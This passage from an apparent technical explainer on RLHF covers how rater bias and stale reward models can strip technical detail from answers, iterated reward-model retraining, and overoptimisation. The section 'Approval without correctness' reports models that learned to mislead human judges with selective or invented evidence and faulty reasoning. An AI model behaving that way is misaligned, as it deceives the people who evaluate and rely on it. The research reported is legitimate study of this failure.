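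A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "easy to read" will answer the same way every time and pass every consistency test. This limit matters especially for technical detail. The researchers recognise the problem and recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or checking statistically whether groups whose ratings are otherwise similar respond differently to the same item. For the salt question, a developer could compare chemists with other raters who make similar choices on everyday questions. If the chemists chose answer B and the others chose A, repeating the question would only confirm the split. Asking the others why they chose A could show whether they had considered the temperature limit and found it unnecessary, or had never realised that it mattered.

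## How technical content can drop out of a model's answers

If a model stops mentioning the temperature at which road salt fails, little harm is done. But the same thing could happen across many subjects, until the model gives simple answers even to people who need exact ones. This could come about in five steps:

1. Raters choose simple answers more often than technical ones.
2. The reward model learns to score the simple style highly, whatever an answer contains.
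3. Training makes simple answers far more common than the raters' choices alone would justify.
4. The policy rarely writes technical answers.
5. New comparisons of the policy's answers include few technical ones, so they reveal little about how good those answers have become.

Raters may have a good reason for their choices in step 1, because an early model's technical answers are often wrong. Or they may just prefer answers that are easy to read. The two examples below, which are invented along with their numbers, show why the difference matters. In both, a model answers science questions either in a technical style, with mechanisms, quantities and conditions, or in a simple style without them. At first, it uses each style half the time.

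### Case A: fair raters and a stale reward model

Suppose an early model's technical answers are right 40% of the time and its simple answers 80% of the time. Suppose also that errors in the two styles are independent. Raters compare one answer of each style and choose the right one, or toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. The table shows the pairs from this model and from a later one whose technical answers are right 90% of the time.

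| Technical answer | Simple answer | Early pairs | Later pairs | Raters choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 32% | 72% | Either, by coin toss |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 18% | Technical |
| Wrong | Right | 48% | 8% | Simple |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 2% | Either, by coin toss |

Simple answers win 70% of the early pairs, 48% outright and another 22% from the 44% decided by a coin toss. These raters have no preference for simplicity. But if the reward model can recognise an answer's style and can't tell whether the answer is right, it does best by scoring simple answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

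The developers then train the language model on science problems, and the trained model produces the later pairs of answers. Raters would now choose the technical answer 55% of the time. If the developers run RLHF with the old reward model and β at 0.5, the exponential formula for the ideal policy squares the old odds of 7 to 3 in favour of simple answers. Simple answers become 5.4 times as common as technical ones, and the technical share falls from 50% to about 15.5%. With a reward model fitted to comparisons of the later answers, the odds would be (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.5 to 1, in favour of technical answers, and their share would rise to about 60%.

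The old reward model matches the raters' choices on 70% of early pairs but only 45% of later ones, which is worse than chance.

This outcome assumes that the reward model can detect only style. A reward model that could also recognise correct answers would learn, from the same early labels, that right answers always beat wrong ones and that style makes no difference when both answers are right or both are wrong. The age of the labels would then do no harm. Real reward models probably fall between these two cases, so this failure is most likely in subjects where the reward model is poor at judging correctness and the policy has recently improved.

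### Case B: raters who favour simple answers

Suppose raters choose the simple answer 60% of the time, regardless of which answer is correct. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.5, training cuts the share of technical answers from 50% to about 31%.

Fresh labels from the same raters would also show 60%, so the policy would end up the same. The table compares the results for the later model, which answers correctly 85% of the time before RLHF.

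| | Fair raters, stale reward model | Fair raters, up-to-date reward model | Biased raters, any labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the technical answer | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| Reward model predicts | 30% | 55% | 40% |
| Technical share after training | 15.5% | 60% | 31% |
| Correct answers after training | 82% | 86% | 83% |

The stale reward model does more damage here than the biased raters do, but only because of the numbers chosen.

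The same biased raters would raise the early model's share of correct answers from 60% to about 68%, because its technical answers are usually wrong. Developers who checked accuracy at that stage would therefore have no reason to suspect the raters.

### When few technical answers remain

Developers often run RLHF more than once. Suppose they keep using the stale reward model and start each round from the previous round's policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy. The odds against technical answers then multiply by 5.4 each round. The table shows how many of 10,000 randomly sampled pairs would include one answer of each style. Only these pairs can show how raters compare the two styles. The last column gives the standard error of the measured preference if raters choose the technical answer in 55% of those pairs.

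| Rounds | Technical share | Pairs with one of each style | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 15.5% | about 2,600 | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 3.3% | about 630 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 0.6% | about 120 | 4.5 points |

After one round, new labels would still clearly show that raters now prefer technical answers, but after three rounds, a true preference of 55% would be hard to distinguish from indifference. Step 5 of the chain therefore adds much to the problem only after several rounds or with a weak KL penalty.

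Recovery can also be slow, even with a perfect reward model. If the developers replace the stale reward model after one round but continue training from the policy it produced, the share of technical answers rises only from 15.5% to about 21.5% in the next round, because the KL penalty now keeps the model close to a policy that rarely gives technical answers. It would take five such rounds for technical answers to become the majority again, whereas restarting from the pre-RLHF model would bring them to 60% in one round.

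### Missing limits in science summaries

From both examples, we would expect finished models to leave out technical content. Summaries are a good place to look for this because they can be compared with the original text to see what is missing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The summaries came from ten models, none newer than early 2025.

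Two experts recorded whether the conclusions in each text were broad in any of three ways:

- They described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such statements generics.
- They gave a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- They recommended an action.

Across all the models, the summaries had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the original abstracts had.

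The original conclusion of one drug trial included two weekly doses, a 26-week period, a comparison with a placebo and a lack of effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's version left out these details and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. In another case, the same model kept the medical abbreviations for blood clots and joint replacements but dropped the 90-day limit on the finding.

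Newer models tended to do worse. On the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of the originals contained a broad conclusion. With a plain request for a summary, the models' figures were:

| Model family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Llama | Llama 2 51% | Llama 3.3 89% |
| Claude | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
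| DeepSeek | none tested | DeepSeek 46% |

The differences between Claude models and the original abstracts were not statistically significant. The comparison between generations is also imperfect, because the researchers used most of the newer models through chat websites, where the settings were unknown, and the older models in this table through an API.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds that they would draw a broad conclusion. The share of broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek but fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5.

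Human experts summarized the same full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Writers with a general audience might have done worse than these experts.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that RLHF may be part of the cause, because raters may give lower marks to hedged answers or to precise but complex ones. This is close to the chain described above, but they did not test it, since they did not compare any model before and after RLHF. They also suggest another possible cause, which is that further training may have made the models forget earlier skills. To support the RLHF explanation, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, made fewer broad claims than most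 of the other new models. But a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product.

One of their results fits the RLHF explanation poorly. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at temperature 0.7, a more random setting. If preference training had made broad claims the models' most probable wording, such claims should have been at least as common at temperature 0. The researchers collected only 400 summaries at this setting, so this evidence is only suggestive.

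The measure also counts some changes that matter little to a reader, such as changing "was associated" to "is associated", so the rates overstate how often a summary lost an important technical detail.

A later experiment helps to explain why raters might let such claims through. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up. Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, which gave 50 sets of ratings each, rated them higher still, although the researchers had predicted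 that laypeople would give higher ratings than the models.

A rater without scientific training may therefore see less wrong with a missing qualification than a scientist would, and replacing that rater with a language model could make this problem worse. But participants rated single sentences rather than choosing between a qualified answer and an unqualified one, so the experiment doesn't establish that such raters would produce biased labels.

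### Approval without correctness

Step 3 of the chain has better evidence, though not specifically for technical detail. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Its 7-billion-parameter models are far weaker than current ones, so the experiment now matters mainly for its design.

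In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained with PPO and then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading task, with three minutes per question. The programs were judged by ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

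| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, which the researchers had trained on Chatbot Arena votes. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The faulty reward is therefore a much more likely cause than the training algorithm.

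The programming result involves no learned reward model because the researchers had too few human judgements to train one. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

After training, the models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty reasoning. Their programs became less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Training pushed the policy toward answers that passed a quick check, which could be elaborate or plain. A model trained this way might add a temperature limit to its answer about salt because the figure looks authoritative, whether or not it is right.

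### Denser prose

The evidence on style mostly suggests that tuned models write less simply than their base models, which have learned only to continue text. Preference training therefore probably doesn't make models write more simply.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, 2024) gave models about the first 500 words of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. This let them compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next. Their main analysis covered 8,290 texts and six models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes.

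The tuned models used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and present participial clauses (such as "evading the blows") at 2 to 5 times. Llama's base models were much closer to human usage. The researchers describe the tuned style as dense and noun-heavy, and larger models showed it about as much as smaller ones.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) later found the same two features in every model and type of writing it tested, except for Qwen models writing stories. Similarly, in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models that revised people's essays added many adjectives and removed many pronouns, even when asked for minimal edits.

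*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses broader measures that combine dozens of grammatical features. Most of its 16 models moved away from conversational prose and toward prose that conveys information and spells out what it refers to. The paper also compares the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that continues text. Fiction changed most between the two, while news and academic writing stayed relatively stable. OpenAI had trained both versions with human feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence that RLHF leaves technical writing unchanged.

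These studies are strong evidence against the idea that tuning makes models write plainly. They are much weaker evidence about technical content, because a sentence with dense grammar can contain very little technical content. For example, "The addition of salt causes a reduction in the freezing point of water, resulting in the melting of the ice" has several nominalisations and a participial clause, but it gives no more information than "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts."

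### Fewer names, dates and measurements

Prose can be dense and still lack specifics. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) asked base models from 2023 and later tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. The tuned models' sentences were longer than those of the newspaper's journalists but easier for a grammar program to analyse. These models also tended to avoid names, dates and measurements.

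This looks like the predicted loss of technical content, but it could also mean that the tuned models guessed less. They received only the article's headline and first three words, so any date or figure not in the headline would often have been a guess. A base model that guesses freely will produce more specifics, many of them false. Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models are more careful about making false statements. The base and tuned models also differed in age, size, training data and prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

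Caution about guessing is a weaker explanation for omissions when the model has been given the facts. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions that language models had paraphrased. The paraphrases were denser and had more complex syntax, but the models often removed references when asked to improve the text, which made dates rarer. Similarly, every limit missing from the overly broad summaries was in the text the model had received. Neither project compared base and tuned models, so the omissions could come from any stage of training.

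A model that hedges less after tuning has not necessarily lost a useful qualification. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence rose with tuning in all nine comparisons, while accuracy changed much less. On one set of school science questions, Llama 3.1's average confidence rose from 49% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. The base model had been far too doubtful, so tuning brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

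### Longer answers that stay informative

One recent result appears to contradict the chain more directly. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and storytelling. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Their measure of information is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. For answers of length n, the entropy rate is

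r = H(answer, given its length n) / n

where H is the total entropy of the tokens.

In base models, longer answers usually had a lower entropy rate, which suggests that they became repetitive. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen3 on coding tasks, the correlation rose from −0.41 to 0.61. Differences in entropy rate also became a much better predictor of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. This is good evidence that the longer answers of tuned models are not just padding.

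But information in this sense is different from technical content. Suppose a model writes "below about −21 °C" half the time and "in extreme cold" the other half. That choice adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the entropy of its answers. A model that always gives the figure adds no entropy at this point, although its answers are more exact. Tuning lowered the average entropy rate in every comparison, but a lower rate doesn't show whether a model has settled on the exact version or the vague one. Cheng and colleagues note that entropy does not directly measure whether an answer is true.

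### Testing the whole chain

Researchers have examined most of the steps separately, with uneven results. For step 1, raters reject jargon in some experiments but give slightly higher scores to complex answers in others. For step 2, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose vague answers more often than specialists did. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) broke down the effect of preference training on a language model with 2 billion parameters into features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The training relied more on features of presentation than on concepts such as honesty.

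The closest analogue to case A is in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026). The researchers arranged for a trait that the judge did not favour to appear mostly in the better answers, and RLHF greatly amplified the trait as a result. This supports steps 2 and 3 together. In case A, simplicity corresponds to the trait and early correctness to quality. But the traits in the paper were features such as a keyword or a brand name, and they were linked to quality much more strongly than simplicity is likely to be linked to correctness by accident.

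No published experiment seems to have followed technical content through all five steps. Comparing a base model with its finished tuned version can't replace such an experiment, because tuning usually combines supervised examples with preference training, and companies rarely publish the details. If a tuned model leaves out a mechanism, it may have learned to do so from supervised examples that left it out.

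A suitable experiment would start with one SFT model and a set of questions from a field such as chemistry. Chemists and non-specialists would label the same pairs of answers, and the researchers would train a separate reward model and policy on each group's labels. At several points in training, chemists would count only the correct mechanisms, quantities and conditions in the policies' answers, so that a policy could not score well by adding jargon or false precision. The researchers would also train a policy for just as long on the SFT model's example answers, without preference labels, to measure how much of the change came from RLHF.

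To tell the two faults apart, the researchers would then collect new labels from both groups on the model's latest answers and repeat RLHF from the original SFT model with each set. If the non-specialists' new labels restored the lost content, the old reward model had become inaccurate as the policy changed. If only the chemists' labels restored it, the non-specialists' labels had been biased from the start.

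## Retraining the reward model on new labels

Labelling the policy's latest answers is also the standard remedy for a stale reward model. Developers alternate between labelling and training, a procedure called iterated RLHF. Each round has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Ask raters to choose between the answers in each pair.
3. Combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones.
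4. Fit a new reward model.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the SFT model or the latest policy.

### What each choice costs

Human labels cost money and take weeks to arrive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. Developers tend to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems, and they hope the model will improve by week four or five. They may have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks in advance. If training falls behind schedule, the raters may label answers from a model the developers have little confidence in.

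Developers also have to choose which models to sample from. The newest policy's answers are the most relevant, but reinforcement learning makes them more alike, so the reward model may learn less from each comparison. Sampling from several versions of the policy gives more variety, but some of the labels then go to answers that the policy no longer writes.

Keeping old labels makes each refit slower. With 1,000 new pairs in each of four rounds, a developer who keeps everything processes 10,000 pairs in total, against 4,000 for one who keeps only the latest batch. The extra computing costs little compared with buying labels, and old labels protect accuracy on older kinds of answer, as the Pythia experiment showed. But they can also keep the reward model from adjusting to newer answers. In the earlier example of a model whose technical answers improve, technical answers won 30% of early comparisons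 with simple ones and would win 55% of later ones. A reward model that detects only style would not favour technical answers unless later labels made up more than four-fifths of those comparisons.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model means repeating all the reinforcement learning in every round. Continuing from the latest policy saves that computation, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from the previous reward model's errors.

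### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop at Anthropic, which updated its reward models and policies about once a week for roughly five weeks. It did so because the reward models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated among high-scoring answers, which training leads the policy to produce. In a calibrated reward model, the score gap between two answers matches how often raters prefer the higher-scoring one, which is 73% of the time when the gap is 1.

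A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. This test can miss errors that both reward models share, so it may understate the problem.

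Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data, and collected more of them by letting raters talk to the latest policies. They trained the final reward model on labels for answers from three sources. The last column shows its accuracy.

| Source of answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
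| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The reward model had been trained on all three kinds of answer, so staleness does not explain its fall in accuracy from 74% to 67%. The researchers attribute the fall to better answers being harder to tell apart. Retraining may therefore keep a reward model up to date without keeping its accuracy constant.

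To check that the policy's improvement didn't come only from having more labels, Bai and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size. One had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the starting model, and the other had about 15,000 from each source. They trained a reward model and then a policy on each dataset, with the same settings, and raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. This is unusually direct evidence that newer answers help. But each policy was also trained on prompts from its own dataset, so the prompts differed too. The researchers also thought their raters had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to drift.

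Some overoptimisation remained despite the weekly updates. Raters' preferences between checkpoints of the final policies did not match the reward model's predictions, and the researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

A year later, Meta used the same approach on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five successive RLHF versions of the model. It says that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new version's answers, so Meta gathered new labels before each round of training. It supports this claim by citing earlier work, not by measuring a decline in Llama 2's own reward models.

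Meta kept its old labels and the public datasets it had started with, and saw no harm from the public data. Raters compared answers from different versions of the model, which added variety and showed whether the new version was better than the last.

Relying too heavily on recent data caused one problem. In early rounds of RLHF, Meta fine-tuned its model on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. For the third version, it used only answers sampled from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures. These answers were used to train the policy, so the case isn't evidence about old labels for the reward model. But it suggests that a skill can fade when the latest data contain too little of it, which could also happen to technical explanation.

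To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its models with a separate reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Meta suspected that regularly updating its own reward model had helped. It could not confirm this without a comparison run in which that model stayed fixed.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The companies' reports do not separate the effects of the individual choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separates them by using models small enough to train many times. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters.

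In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then fitted a new reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

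The table compares three ways of using the labels when the policy restarts from the SFT model in each round.

| Labels used in round four | Pairs | Gold score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All four rounds | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Equal samples from each round | 1,000 | Slightly higher than with the latest round only |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Well above round one at high KL |

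In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. By round four, it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods.

The method that kept only the latest labels gives the clearest evidence about staleness because it had the same number of labels in round four as in round one. Its improvement must therefore come from the newer answers rather than extra data. Keeping all the labels seems to help mostly because there are more of them, since an equal-sized sample from all four rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 labels on the SFT model's answers alone, so their results don't show how much a larger initial dataset could achieve without retraining. Anthropic's equal-sized comparison partly addresses this question.

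The policy's starting point mattered at least as much. When the researchers sampled labels equally from all rounds and restarted from the SFT model, results improved every round. When they sampled labels the same way but continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two. It did not recover in rounds three and four, when its average gold score stayed at or below zero even though the reward model was being trained on its answers. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so there were few different answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

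A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous starting point and the policy that training produced from it, by averaging their parameters:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × trained policy

Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the latest policy. The compromise improved steadily but never did as well as restarting, and it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model. The drawback of restarting is that the policy has only one round of training to move away from the SFT model.

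Gains became smaller after about three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. The size of the reward models may partly explain this, since even the larger one had about a fortieth of the gold model's parameters. More rounds cannot correct errors that occur because a reward model is too small to represent the raters' judgements.

Besides comparing average scores, Wolf and colleagues put the scores of both reward models on a common scale and measured the distance between the two distributions. In every round the distance grew again at high KL, most rapidly in the first round. A small distance would not prove that the models agree, because the measure doesn't account for which answer received which score. For example, if both models had the same symmetric distribution of scores, the distance would be zero even if one model ranked the answers in the opposite order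 from the other.

As in the earlier gold-model experiments, the labels here have no bias and no errors from tired or careless raters, so the results probably overstate what four rounds of human labelling would achieve with the same number of labels.

### When the policy supplies the reward model's data

Retraining creates a feedback loop because the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy generates the answers that the next reward model is trained on. The earlier straight-line case, where answer quality is highest with two examples, shows how this loop can fail even when every label is correct.

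The early labels make the line slope upward, so the policy moves to three or four examples. New labels on those answers reverse the slope, and the policy moves back to zero or one. A developer who keeps only the latest labels could repeat this cycle forever without settling on two examples. Weighting both batches equally gives a slope of zero, so the policy gets no guidance on how many examples to include.

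In the same example, the cycle ends for the two-parameter reward model if the developer keeps both batches of labels. The later labels add a second equation, a + 7b = −3, which together with the first determines the true formula. The reward model then gives its highest score to answers with two examples, even though no rater has seen one.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse the loop mathematically. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual training objective, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from refitting on the policy's answers. If training took the refit into account, it would follow this gradient:

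dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

PPO and similar methods use only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. They leave out the steering term, a product that measures how changing the policy would change the refitted reward model, and how that would in turn change the scores of the policy's answers.

The steering term amounts to an adjustment to each answer's score:

adjusted score = r(answer) + g · I(answer)

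Here I(answer) is the answer's influence: how the refitted parameters would change if that answer counted slightly more in the reward model's training. The vector g is the direction in which changing the parameters most increases the average score of the policy's answers. The adjustment is therefore positive when labelling more answers like this one would raise the policy's scores after the refit.

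Computing the influence exactly is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it by ignoring the curvature of the training loss and considering only the effect of an answer's label on its own score. If the reward model learns from numerical ratings with a squared-error loss, the adjustment becomes

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where U is the answer's true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive its score is to the reward model's parameters. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them. Suppose one answer scores 4 but is worth only 1, while another scores 3 and is worth 3. If the sensitivity is 1 and the adjustment has a weight of 0.5, the overrated answer drops to 2.5 and the accurately scored one wins.

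The exact steering term is less clearly beneficial than this simplified version, because it favours any answer whose label would raise the policy's average score after retraining, even if the policy's answers don't deserve that score.

Training that ignores the steering term can lead to what the researchers call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers fails to remove those errors or even reinforces them. New labels may correct the score of one overrated kind of answer, but by then the policy has shifted to another. If the reward model could match the raters' verdict on every answer, r − U would be zero after each refit and the adjustment would vanish. Collapse therefore requires a reward model that is too simple or is trained on too few labels.

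Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), the proposed correction, adds the simplified adjustment to the score during policy training. One version uses the true quality, which developers don't normally know. The other, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, lookahead treats the answer as still overrated.

The researchers first tested FPO using the true quality in artificial tasks where the policy chooses a list of numbers. In one task, only three of the 50 numbers affected quality, and the reward model was linear. Ordinary retraining led the policy to change the 47 irrelevant numbers, and quality fell, while FPO came close to the best choice. In a second task, the reward model was a small neural network. Ordinary retraining again missed the best choice, but FPO reached it.

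Two changes to the second task improved ordinary retraining without FPO. Widening the network's two layers from 32 units each to 256 largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past label, instead of only the latest 50, let ordinary retraining approach the best choice, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. These improvements match the straight-line example, in which a flexible reward model with both batches of labels found the right answer.

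Gauthier and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and learned from the one with the best score or adjusted score. The reward model learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference answer, labeled by a frozen Llama model. A different language model judged the finished policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

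| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the frozen model's preferences, against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% figure overstates the value of foresight. The version that produced it queried the frozen model on all eight answers to choose between them, while ordinary retraining queried it only to label the chosen answer. This extra information may account for some of the gain. Lookahead didn't have it, but its smaller gain comes from a single training run.

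The frozen model also rated answers in an unusual way, by how predictable their wording was to it. A truthfulness test doesn't directly measure how well answers do by that standard. The experiment also compared only the finished policies, so it doesn't show that ordinary retraining made a language model's answers worse over time.

Experiments have therefore shown that collapse is a risk in small artificial tasks, but whether it is a risk for language models is still an open question. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, ordinary retraining improved results every round when they kept all the labels and restarted the policy. For most developers, those two choices and a larger reward model look like better-supported precautions than FPO.

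### What laboratories disclose now

Little public information exists about current practice. Lambert notes that the need for on-policy labels is not well documented, and that the best-known evidence for repeated rounds still comes from reports on early Claude models and Llama 2. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released both its full human preference data and its collection methods.

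Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes how the model judged its own answers to open-ended prompts against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating this judge on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. The judge's training therefore keeps up with changes in how the policy writes, but its accuracy on essays and explanations depends on how well that training carries over from checkable problems.

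Papers from 2026 take both approaches. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge throughout training. It changes the criteria instead, giving the newest one half the weight and dividing the rest among the earlier ones. The policy can't alter a frozen judge, and scores under the same criterion stay comparable throughout a run. But new criteria don't teach the judge anything about unfamiliar answers.

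*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains an AI critic alongside an agent, a model that acts over many steps. The critic comments on each attempt, and the agent tries again. Revising with the critic's comments improved the reward more than retrying without them, and the advantage was larger late in training. The paper attributes the larger advantage to the two models developing together. But the comparison didn't include a frozen critic, so the agent may just have become better at using feedback.

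These are research methods, and they are little evidence of how the largest developers train the models they release. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the reward model or AI judge used to train a model was up to date when training ended.

### Problems that new labels leave in place

Retraining can fix staleness if the reward model is flexible enough and the new answers are varied enough. It does not fix label bias, such as the raters' preference for simple answers in the earlier example. A reward model that predicts biased labels more accurately could even help the policy satisfy that bias more fully.

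When Anthropic collected its early data, Bai and colleagues told raters to reward honest answers, but the raters often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Weekly retraining on new labels from the same raters would have kept the reward model up to date with their preferences, including their preference for answers with broken links.

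New labels also can't teach the reward model about answers that nobody samples. When testing for harmful behaviour, Anthropic's raters picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. The labels therefore contained a lot of information about what to avoid and little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much, because the policies rarely wrote the better reply, which would explain why the request is harmful. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future.

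When technical content has become rare in the policy's answers, developers can bring it back into the comparisons by explicitly asking the policy for mechanisms and limits, sampling from an earlier model, or paying specialists to write answers. Labels on the earlier model's answers may reflect mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. These comparisons will help only if the raters can tell whether the technical details are right.

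## Correcting or limiting a reward model without new human labels

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to make better use of existing ones. Some methods refit the reward model to suit the current policy's answers. Others limit the harm from the reward model's errors, or replace part of its score with something easier to check.

### Reweighting old comparisons

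Importance weighting refits the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons in which the current policy would be likely to write both answers.

The weight follows from the loss that the refit is meant to minimise. For a given prompt, the reward model's average loss on pairs from the current policy is

sum over pairs of now(a) × now(b) × loss(a, b)

where now(a) is the probability that the current policy writes answer a. Multiplying and dividing each term by the SFT model's probabilities for the same two answers leaves the sum unchanged, but turns it into an average over the SFT model's pairs:

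sum over pairs of SFT(a) × SFT(b) × w(a, b) × loss(a, b)

with w(a, b) = [now(a) / SFT(a)] × [now(b) / SFT(b)]

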